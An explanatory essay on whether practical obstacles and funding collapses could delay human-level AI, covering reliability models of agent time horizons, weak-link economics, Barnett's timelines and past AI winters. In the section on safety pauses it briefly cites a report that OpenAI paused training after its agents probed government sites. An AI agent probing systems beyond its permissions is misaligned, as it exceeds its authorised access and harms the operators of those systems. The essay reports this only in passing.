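# Whether practical obstacles and funding cycles could delay human-level AI

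## What it means for feasible AI to arrive late

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the work people do at least as well as they do. No existing system can do this, but several of the largest technology companies are trying to build one that can, and some of their leaders think they are only a few years away. Philosophers and computer scientists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether a machine could ever reach that level. Even if human-level AI is feasible, it may come much later than its builders expect. Some kinds of work may remain hard to automate reliably long after a machine has done them well in a demonstration. Investors, who fund much of the research, may also lose patience before the researchers finish.

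Human-level AI is delayed if it arrives, but later than the technology alone would allow. Nobody can observe the date when it would otherwise have arrived, so every estimate of a delay depends on an assumption about how fast AI would have improved without practical obstacles and funding cycles.

### Possible, built, and when

People first walked on the Moon in 1969 and last did so in 1972, although engineers still know how rockets work. Whether something is possible, whether anyone will build it, and when they will build it are separate questions, and a firm answer to one settles little about the others.

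In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave two arguments that machines can reach human-level intelligence. The first is that if the brain is a machine, and if people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, then the simulation will be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too, and faster. A critic could reply that non-physical processes steer the brain, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck, but Chalmers thought both unlikely.

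Even if both arguments succeed, they give no useful date. Chalmers's conclusion includes the words "before long", which he defined as within centuries. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His reason was that researchers were not close to finding the right algorithms, and faster hardware would not solve that problem. Those guesses predate the present generation of AI systems and deserve little weight now, but his separation of feasibility from timing holds up better.

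### Defeaters and speed bumps

Chalmers qualified each step of his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters". After he presented the argument in a 2009 talk, a post on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had left AI undefined and that the phrase amounted to "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the argument is nearly uninformative, because its conclusion is only that AI will come unless something stops it.

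In the published paper, Chalmers defined a defeater more tightly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition assumes that someone who can do a thing, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. If the capacity exists but the machine does not appear, the cause must therefore be motivational or situational. Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Situational defeaters include disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of resources.

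On this scheme, a task that nobody knows how to automate is not a defeater, because the capacity is missing. It only lengthens the period that "before long" has to cover. A loss of funding is harder to classify. A laboratory with a promising design and no money faces unfavourable circumstances, while investors who would rather put their money elsewhere lack the motive. Chalmers conceded in a footnote that the line is blurry for resource limits, since a shortage may stop people from using a capacity or may mean that they never had it. For example, a design that would work if someone spent ten trillion dollars on it provides the capacity in theory but not in practice.

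He did not expect a lack of money to be the main obstacle. He granted that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but thought that foreseeable energy would probably suffice for many generations of better-than-human systems, and that those systems would probably find more. He thought something similar applied to financial resources, and judged motivational defeaters the most likely. His argument about money is weak for the period before human-level AI, though, because half of it relies on smarter-than-human machines to find new resources, and those machines would not exist yet.

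Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), listed "speed bumps" that would slow progress towards AI without necessarily ending it. Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could end. Researchers could use up the easy discoveries and find that each new one takes more effort than the last. Society could collapse, or people could decide they do not want AI. Chip-making provides some evidence that discoveries get harder. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* adds that AI systems able to do research could more than make up for this decline in research productivity, but that can help only once such systems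 exist.

The list of speed bumps has no separate entry for investors losing patience. Muehlhauser and Salamon counted economic incentive among the forces that would speed up AI development. In 2012, the leading experiments cost little by present standards, so few people had reason to worry about the expense.

### How money turns into better AI

Developers train current AI systems by running a learning program over enormous quantities of text, images and practice problems, adjusting the systems until their predictions and actions improve. This takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI systems. To get more compute, companies buy chips and build data centres. Spending on such long-lasting assets is called capital expenditure, and for AI it now runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Companies also pay researchers to look for ways to get more out of each calculation.

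Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, the compute a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in computing hardware by about 2.5 a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying these gains (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. Because each factor is uncertain, the product is even more uncertain.

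Much of this growth depends on money. If investment stayed level, the other two factors would give growth of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 times a year. That is still fast, but it is probably an overestimate, because research also needs money for salaries and for compute to test ideas.

More effective compute has so far yielded more capable models. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the horizon at a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of acceleration towards the end. More capable models attract paying customers, whose payments help fund the next round of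 chips and salaries. Where revenue falls short, investors cover the difference because they expect the revenue to come later.

The expectation that human-level AI will arrive soon is a poor guide to whether it will. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest most often make the boldest predictions, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other. Some companies may also spend because they fear a rival will build it first, whatever they privately believe about the date.

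Investment pays for better models, and revenue from those models helps fund the next ones, but this cycle can fail when a task is too hard. If a system drafts contracts correctly nineteen times in twenty, a law firm may still have to check all twenty drafts to find the bad one. The firm then saves less than the success rate suggests and will pay less for the system, so the developers gain little in sales from having improved the model.

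Revenue can come late even when the AI system works. Employers have to reorganise before a new technology pays, and Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads through existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But widespread use does not guarantee large profits, and a company that borrowed to buy chips has to repay its lenders on a fixed schedule.

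Funders can withdraw for reasons that have little to do with AI. An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit, public backlash and a technical plateau among the conditions that could bring another one. A rise in interest rates could leave a laboratory without money while its research was going well.

These failures can compound. Tasks that remain hard for AI hold down revenue, weak revenue discourages investors, and researchers with less money make slower progress on those tasks. How much delay this would cause depends on whether progress comes mainly from scale or from ideas, which researchers disagree about. Genewein and colleagues reason that the cost of AI may become a major bottleneck if progress relies solely on scaling, but only a marginal friction if new algorithms drive most of it. They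 are writing about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people. The same reasoning applies to reaching human level, but a funding shortage would be worse at that stage because developers would have less AI labour to replace the researchers they can no longer afford.

Safety pauses and legal limits can also delay AI, but they differ in kind from practical obstacles and funding shortages. OpenAI paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026) and paused training again in September (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). In such cases a company has the money and methods to continue but chooses to wait, or a government makes it wait.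 Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater, and a decision can remove it in a way that no decision can remove a technical difficulty. The two kinds of cause can overlap, since a law that forbids unsupervised AI in hospitals also cuts the revenue that hospitals would have supplied.

### What has to arrive

Definitions of human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), vary in how much they require. Chalmers meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they describe another definition in use that covers only cognitive work a person could do remotely. "Nearly all the work people do" is more demanding than any of these. It includes nursing, plumbing and roofing as well as law and programming.

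Including physical work in the definition of human-level AI makes a late arrival more likely. If AI masters desk work in year D and physical work in year P, it masters both in whichever year is later, max(D, P). Adding physical work therefore can't bring the date forward, and it pushes the date back if P comes after D. There is reason to expect a later P, because a developer can copy a program in seconds, while someone has to manufacture each robot, and trials with real objects can run only as fast as the objects move. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in general robotics outside their report, so their tenfold yearly growth is not a forecast of P. Because the definition includes the word "nearly", a few trades that AI had not mastered would not delay the arrival of human-level AI, but manual work as a whole would.

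Survey answers vary widely with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Sarma and colleagues report, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The 69-year gap is not a safe measure of the delay respondents expect from practical obstacles. The RAND review does say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but it also counts the gap among framing effects, in which a change of wording changes the answer.

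Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. Human-level AI is defined by what systems can do, so it could arrive before most employers adopt it. But the systems must be able to do the work dependably and under the same conditions as people. A robot that wires a house once, in a staged demonstration, does not meet that standard. Slow adoption by employers delays human-level AI only to the extent that it leaves developers with less money to finish building it.

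### How a delay would show

A given slowdown in progress causes a longer delay if human-level AI was further off to begin with. Suppose the technology would take another five years to develop at the current pace. If all progress stopped for two years and then resumed at that pace, the delay would be two years. If progress instead slowed to a fraction f of that pace, the delay would be 5 × (1/f − 1) years. Progress at about 71 percent of the original pace would therefore cause a two-year delay, while a ten-year delay would require progress at one third of the original pace for fifteen years. If the technology had been twenty years away, progress at two thirds of the original pace would be enough to cause a ten-year delay.

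The clearest evidence against a delay would be capabilities continuing to improve at the same rate after spending fell. Weaker evidence would be AI systems improving at messy, real jobs as quickly as they improve on tests, along with revenue growing fast enough that developers did not need new investors.

A delay of about two years would look like an interruption. Companies would cancel orders for data centres and place them again a year or two later, and time horizons would stop rising for a while and then start again. For hard tasks, dependable products would reach customers a couple of years after the first convincing demonstrations, in one kind of work after another.

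The signs of a ten-year delay would have to persist. Several generations of larger models would fail at the same tasks, researchers would move to other fields, and investors would stay away even after credit became cheap again. A single bad year for spending would fit a two-year delay and a ten-year delay equally well, and the absence of an expected model could reflect a safety pause rather than a delay of either length. Growth in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete at a 50 percent success rate, would not rule out a long delay either. Those horizons could keep lengthening for years while people still did the work that has to go right almost every time.

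## Arguments that some human tasks will resist automation

Most arguments that human-level AI will take a long time are based on a reason to expect machines to master a particular kind of work last. The oldest of these arguments is about physical work.

### Perception and movement

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but nobody knew how to give a computer the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the 1980s, and researchers now call the pattern Moravec's paradox.

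Moravec used evolution to explain why some physical skills that people find easy are hard to automate. Natural selection worked on seeing, balancing and grasping for many millions of years, and on abstract reasoning for a far shorter time. Skills with a long history of selection rely on complex mechanisms that people are barely aware of using. Engineers find it hard to copy a skill that nobody can describe, so they are likely to automate much physical work late.

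The last step has weakened since 1988. Programmers then had to write down rules, and nobody could write adequate rules for recognising a face. Current systems learn to recognise faces well from examples, without their developers having to describe the skill. But learning needs data, and while people had already written the text that language models learn from, nobody had recorded the forces in an electrician's fingers as she feeds cable through a wall. Developers have to produce that record with robots or simulators. This is a reason to expect a delay, but the length of the delay depends on how fast they can gather data, and the age of a skill in evolutionary history is a poor guide to that speed. Chalmers's point that designers can plan ahead, as evolution could not, applies to hands as much as to reasoning.

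*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses an economic model to distinguish physical tasks that are costly to automate from those that are impossible to automate. If the supply of compute has a ceiling, people can keep some physical work because automating it costs too much. If compute grows without limit, people keep that work only if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. Moravec's observation is a reason to expect high costs but not infinite ones.

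### Small errors over long tasks

The reliability argument applies to desk work too. It assumes that a long job is a series of steps, that failure at any step ruins the whole job, and that each step has a small, independent chance of failing. The job's chance of success is then the product of the chances for each step. At 99 percent success per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step job succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. To make a system equally reliable on jobs ten times as long, a developer has to cut the error rate per step to about a tenth.

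Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this idea into a model of time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an AI agent has the same risk of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task's length increases by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-day task.

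On this model, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50 percent horizon. For 80 percent the multiplier is 0.32, and for 99 percent it is about one seventieth. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would therefore be 99 percent dependable only on tasks of about seven minutes. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the model also gives the wait between completing a task half the time and completing it dependably:

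| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50 percent horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.32 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90 percent | 0.15 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99 percent | about 1/70 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9 percent | about 1/700 | 66 months | 38 months |

Each further "nine" of reliability takes about two more years at the slower pace and a little over one at the faster. A forecaster who used the 50 percent horizon as the arrival date would be early by roughly these amounts.

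Ord based the model on about 170 research and engineering tasks assembled by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It fitted the AI results reasonably well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI system in the data, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 implied by Ord's model. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate would fall to about 6 percent on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or that the figures may mix people of different ability. He also warned that the tasks were unusual, since a computer could score all of them and none involved working with other agents.

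By February 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), in which k = 1 means a constant risk and a smaller k means a risk that falls as the task proceeds. He found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A falling risk improves the outlook for AI on very long tasks but worsens it on short tasks with a strict standard, because more of the failures come early. With k at 0.6, the 99 percent horizon shrinks from one seventieth of the 50 percent horizon to less than a thousandth, or about 25 seconds for the agent with the eight-hour horizon. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long as Hamilton's. Ord called the horizons at this level "deeply uncertain", which also applies to the lower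 rows of the table.

Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose a test contains easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk. The successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones, so the combined curve will flatten as if the risk were falling, even though it is constant in every task. To learn more, researchers have to run the same task several times.

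Letting an agent try again, the usual reply to the reliability argument, helps less if its attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Zhao reports, from earlier work by Nguyen and Fithian, that all of those repeated runs of a task in METR's data had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with roughly 60 percent if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. If each attempt succeeded half the time, five independent attempts would produce at least one success in 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent, of cases. But suppose an agent always completes 40 percent of a set of tasks, never completes another 40 percent, and completes the rest half the time. Its success rate on a single attempt is also 50 percent, but five attempts raise it only to 59 percent.

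Retrying also requires a way to identify the good attempt. Software tests and formal proof checkers do this with little effort for some programming and mathematics. Elsewhere, checkers make mistakes that limit what retries can achieve. If half of all attempts are good, and the checker passes every good one and a tenth of the bad ones, then about 9 percent of the accepted work is bad, however many times the agent tries. For much work, the checker is a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of human verification, rather than automation, as the bottleneck to growth.

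A better reply is that an agent may catch its own errors before they do harm. The arithmetic at the start assumes that any error ruins the whole job. An agent that makes errors on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent, and completes 90 percent of its 100-step jobs instead of 37 percent. This helps even when nobody can start again, as in surgery or driving, provided there is time to correct the error. The argument still largely holds for robust tasks, meaning those that must be done reliably in all the conditions in which people do them, including rare ones. It holds especially for robust tasks in which errors cause harm immediately.

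### When people still do the rest

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI does nine of them instantly at no cost. If all the workers move to the remaining hour of work, which takes as long as before, they can make at most ten times as many products, however good the AI becomes at the other nine. In general, if AI takes over a share a of the working time and does that work s times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a + a/s). With a at 90 percent and s at 10, that factor is 5.3. As s grows without limit, it approaches ten.

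Economists call the slow parts weak links. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal theory of weak links to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and to later work by Charles Jones. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since applied the idea to AI. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI in their model can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but slowly improving human labour holds back growth because the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

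How much the remaining human tasks hold back growth depends on how easily other tasks can substitute for them. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions and rises as it becomes easier to make up for less of one task with more of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a ceiling on output when compute is unlimited and AI can do a share α of the tasks: L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour. The formula describes research, but the same algebra works for other output. If α is 90 percent and σ is zero, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone, as in the example above. If σ is one half, it is a hundred times. Even modest substitution therefore raises the ceiling a lot, but nobody knows the value of σ for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

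The weak-links argument assumes that some tasks will remain with people, so it cannot show that any will. It also concerns output rather than what AI systems can do, so weak links would delay human-level AI mainly through lost revenue, and a tenfold rise in output would probably keep investors interested. Developers would also have more reason to automate the remaining tasks as fewer were left. If people still did a tenth of all tasks, automating half of those would raise the limit on output from ten times its original level to twenty times. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another growth model, also from 2026, in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

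### Barnett's case for long timelines

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, later a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, wrote a blog post giving three reasons to expect transformative AI to come late. He argued that people overestimate how general AI technology is, that new technologies usually take decades to spread, and that regulation would slow AI, as he thought it had slowed nuclear power. He concluded that these effects added a few decades to existing forecasts and that it was hard to see transformative AI arriving within fifty years.

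Barnett based his argument about generality on history. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected too much from success at chess, and he thought people were probably making the same mistake about recent progress. The record supports him on chess. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the period, according to which young AI scientists believed that explaining great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Chess programs later beat the best human players but could do nothing else. The analogy is weaker for language models, because a single training process enables them to translate, write programs and answer legal questions.

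Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, from late 2024, argues that researchers test AI on neatly packaged tasks with clear answers, such as the bar exam, because those are easy to score. They do not test it on running a classroom of eight-year-olds, so they cannot see what would go wrong there. The essay compares this to a robot that wins Olympic medals in skiing and swimming before anyone has entered it in a sport with an opponent. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a reader of the essay objected that many of its examples require access to records and authority more than intelligence. Still, there is little basis for confidence that AI can or cannot do a task it has not been tested on.

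Critics of Barnett's post focused on deployment delays. One argued that a system able to do every part of a human job could start work within weeks, as a skilled immigrant does, because it would need no new workflow. Another accepted that deployment and regulation would cause delays, but of about five years rather than several decades. Barnett was asking when AI would have a wide impact, but slow adoption can also delay the technology itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that each advance often has to wait until people have used the previous one in the world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* replies that developers can improve some skills, notably coding, inside the laboratory.

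Barnett substantially revised his own forecast in December 2022. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he gave 2047 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that causes the world economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year or has some equally significant effect. He thought the single likeliest date was about 2035. His first reason for the change was that he had become less convinced by the reliability argument. He had thought that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning in which one mistake ruins the result, but using ChatGPT and other models persuaded him that this was no harder than problems they were already solving. He had also come to expect far larger training budgets, thought more about AI speeding up its own development, and cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from twenty years to between three and ten. If there were no coordinated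 delays or catastrophes, and he was not fundamentally wrong about AI, he would bet weakly on a date before 2039. The roughly eight years between that date and his median allow for everything that might go wrong, so they cannot all be attributed to tasks that resist automation.

In 2023, he conceded, before its deadline, a bet against rapid progress. Around the same time, he wrote that he would completely rewrite the section on generality, though he still thought people underrated the argument from regulation.

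*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that by 2025 his median estimate for US economic growth above 5 percent a year was ten to fifteen years away. That threshold is much lower than 30 percent for the world, so the two dates do not show how far his view moved. In the same discussion, his colleague Ege Erdil gave thirty to thirty-five years or more, partly because of Moravec's paradox and partly because AI systems still failed at simple tasks that depend on context. Researchers with the same evidence can thus differ by two decades over how much the hard tasks matter. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts the median for full automation of remote work alone at twenty years. Extrapolating the trend in AI's economic impact gives about ten years, but the essay predicts that the trend will slow.

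### Whether automating AI research is enough

A general reply to all four arguments is that AI only has to master AI research directly, because the automated researchers can then work out how to do the other tasks.

Suppose the hardest tasks need another twenty years of research at the human pace, and AI takes over the research after five. If research then runs ten times as fast, the remaining fifteen years of work take a year and a half, and human-level AI arrives after six and a half years. If research only doubles in speed, human-level AI arrives after twelve and a half. The reply therefore works only if AI research is easier to automate than the tasks it is meant to unlock, and if automating that research makes it much faster.

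There is a good case that AI research will resist automation less than many other tasks. It happens mostly on computers, so Moravec's paradox hardly applies. Reliability also matters less, since a failed experiment wastes time and compute but injures nobody, and researchers can often check a new method by measuring whether the trained model improves. It is harder to check whether they chose the right experiments to spend compute on, because the results may take months.

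The speed-up is more doubtful, because research has weak links too. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a science with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarising, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. The essay quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. Clancy concludes that partial automation does not speed up research at all. He is right about the long run if the human share of the work never shrinks. In the meantime, automating 90 percent of the work could still make research up to ten times as fast, and one such jump would be enough for the six-and-a-half-year case.

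*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a lasting acceleration in AI research would require gains in both capability and efficiency. Greater capability lets AI take over more research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks come to dominate the cost of research and progress slows to the human pace. If efficiency stalls, the number of automated researchers stops growing. Either failure would end the acceleration, so a laboratory could have excellent automated researchers and still see its progress level off.

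Near-term forecasts suggest a smaller effect than the reply requires. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* anticipates that AI systems might double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027, which is well short of full automation. If engineering takes half of a research project's time, doubling its speed makes the whole project only a third faster.

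The reply is least convincing for physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra describes what she calls self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running and growing without human labour. It would need factories, mines, chip plants and robots to operate them. Human-level AI requires less, but its developers still need robots that can handle the variety of ordinary manual work. Automated researchers could improve the designs and run many of the trials in simulation. But if half of the fifteen remaining years in the example consisted of trials with real machines that could not be sped up, the work would still take seven and a half years even if research were instantaneous.

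## What happened when funding collapsed in the past

Funders have withdrawn from AI several times since the 1960s, and investors have withdrawn from other technologies after much larger booms. These episodes are the best evidence of how a funding collapse affects technical progress, but the records are uneven. Economic historians have yearly figures for investment in British railways in the 1840s, while the sums that AI laboratories lost in the 1970s are hard to establish.

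### Machine translation after 1966

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer program that translated a small set of Russian sentences into English. Over the next decade, the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation, largely because they wanted to read Soviet documents. In 1964 they sought advice from a panel of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). An appendix to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts the agencies' total spending at $19.8 million, including $11.9 million from the Department of Defense. Hutchins's history of the report, *ALPAC* (1996), puts the figure nearer $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force's money probably paid for computer equipment.

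The committee found no system that could translate general scientific text without human help. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower and had 29 percent lower comprehension than readers of human translations. There was also no shortage of human translators. One government service had about 4,000 under contract and used around 300 of them in an average month.

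ALPAC printed recent output from four systems beside the sentences from 1954, which were easier to read. The committee called such early samples "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the 1954 program's designers had built it for those sentences, while the later systems, two of them still experimental, had to cope with unprepared text. His objection is fair to the researchers, but it also means that twelve years after the demonstration, nobody had closed the demo-to-product gap, which is the time and work between a system's first convincing demonstration and its dependable use at scale.

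According to Hutchins, the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years. But funding had already begun to fall before the report. Georgetown's project received nothing after 1963, Harvard's ended in 1964, and the Air Force's spending fell from $2.0 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in fiscal 1965. A few projects continued after the report. Wayne State University's ran until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas work in 1978.

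Another twenty years of funding probably would not have produced good machine translation twenty years sooner. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's project, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. But researchers lacked basic knowledge, and he thought nobody could predict how soon they would obtain it. The methods that eventually succeeded learned from large collections of translated text, using computers far more powerful than any available in 1966.

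The committee wanted research on language to continue. In *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the report, it credited machine translation with changing linguistics, because computer analysis had shown that ordinary sentences have many more possible grammatical structures than linguists had assumed. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on research on language and computers, more than the roughly $2 million a year that the agencies had reported spending on translation. Hutchins nevertheless describes a lasting stigma that kept researchers quiet for years about any interest in machine translation. The report therefore probably deprived the field of both money and researchers, some of whom might have done the basic research that Pierce wanted.

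### Lighthill and the American cuts of the 1970s

British AI also depended on very few funders. The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science, and its head, Brian Flowers, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) gave a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence. The council published his survey with replies from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One reply came from Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was the most important AI centre in the country.

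Accounts differ on why the council wanted a review. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council needed help deciding on funding requests. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that it wanted to justify withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, officials already favoured the cut, and Lighthill's criticisms gave them grounds for it. Wikipedia's chronology of AI winters lists a "large decrease" in British AI research in 1973 but gives no sum. In the 1980s, the government put new money into advanced computing through the Alvey programme.

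The U.S. Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Haigh writes that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and that the agency required neither a formal competition nor specific results. A 1963 grant to MIT was worth $2.2 million, according to Techopedia. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research not directly related to military needs, because legislators worried that the armed forces had gained too much power over universities.

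AI had also disappointed its sponsors. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, had predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". But the law covered all the research that ARPA supported, so some AI laboratories would probably have lost money even if their results had been better. According to Wikipedia, the agency cut its funding for academic AI in 1973 and 1974. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of AI in 1983, about a decade later.

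Haigh doubts that the 1970s were a winter for the field as a whole. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% over the longer period from 1969 to 1978.

These numbers are good evidence that people did not abandon AI, but weaker evidence of how research fared. Someone could join SIGART to receive its bulletin without working on AI, whereas the cuts fell on a few laboratories that had the expensive computers. Haigh accepts that those laboratories may have suffered while interest grew elsewhere. How much the cuts slowed progress therefore depends on how much the field relied on work that only the richest laboratories could do.

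### The collapse of the expert systems market

In the 1980s, companies became major funders of AI for the first time. They bought expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of rules. Engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules, ran them on test cases and revised the ones that gave wrong answers. The most famous system, XCON, worked out which parts the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for each customer's order. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Haigh tells this story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), in which one veteran recalls that a new company seemed to form every week.

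Governments joined in, partly because they feared competition from Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. In 1983 DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which included self-driving military vehicles among its test cases. European governments set up their own programmes.

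At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of a worst case in which the military projects failed, Japan gave up, the new companies closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this prospect the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

The market for Lisp machines failed first, in 1987. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of AI companies of the period, lists Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. among the makers. According to *A History of AI*, Sun's general-purpose workstations undercut Lisp machines on price. This was a disaster for the makers, but AI researchers could now buy computing power more cheaply, so the end of the Lisp machine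 is poor evidence that technical progress slowed.

The failure of expert systems had more to do with the difficulty of the work itself. Companies that bought them to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and XCON still struggled to keep up with changes in the company's products. Even at $100,000 each per year, those staff would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. But DEC was a large manufacturer with thousands of complicated orders. Companies with less work for an expert system saved less, and a shortage of AI specialists had made the systems more expensive to run.

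A general shortage of investment probably did not cause the collapse. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time. They too began as disputed ideas in universities and company laboratories, and start-ups sold them to the same kinds of customer. Oracle and its competitors thrived because their databases were useful to almost every large company, and investors could distinguish these products from AI products.

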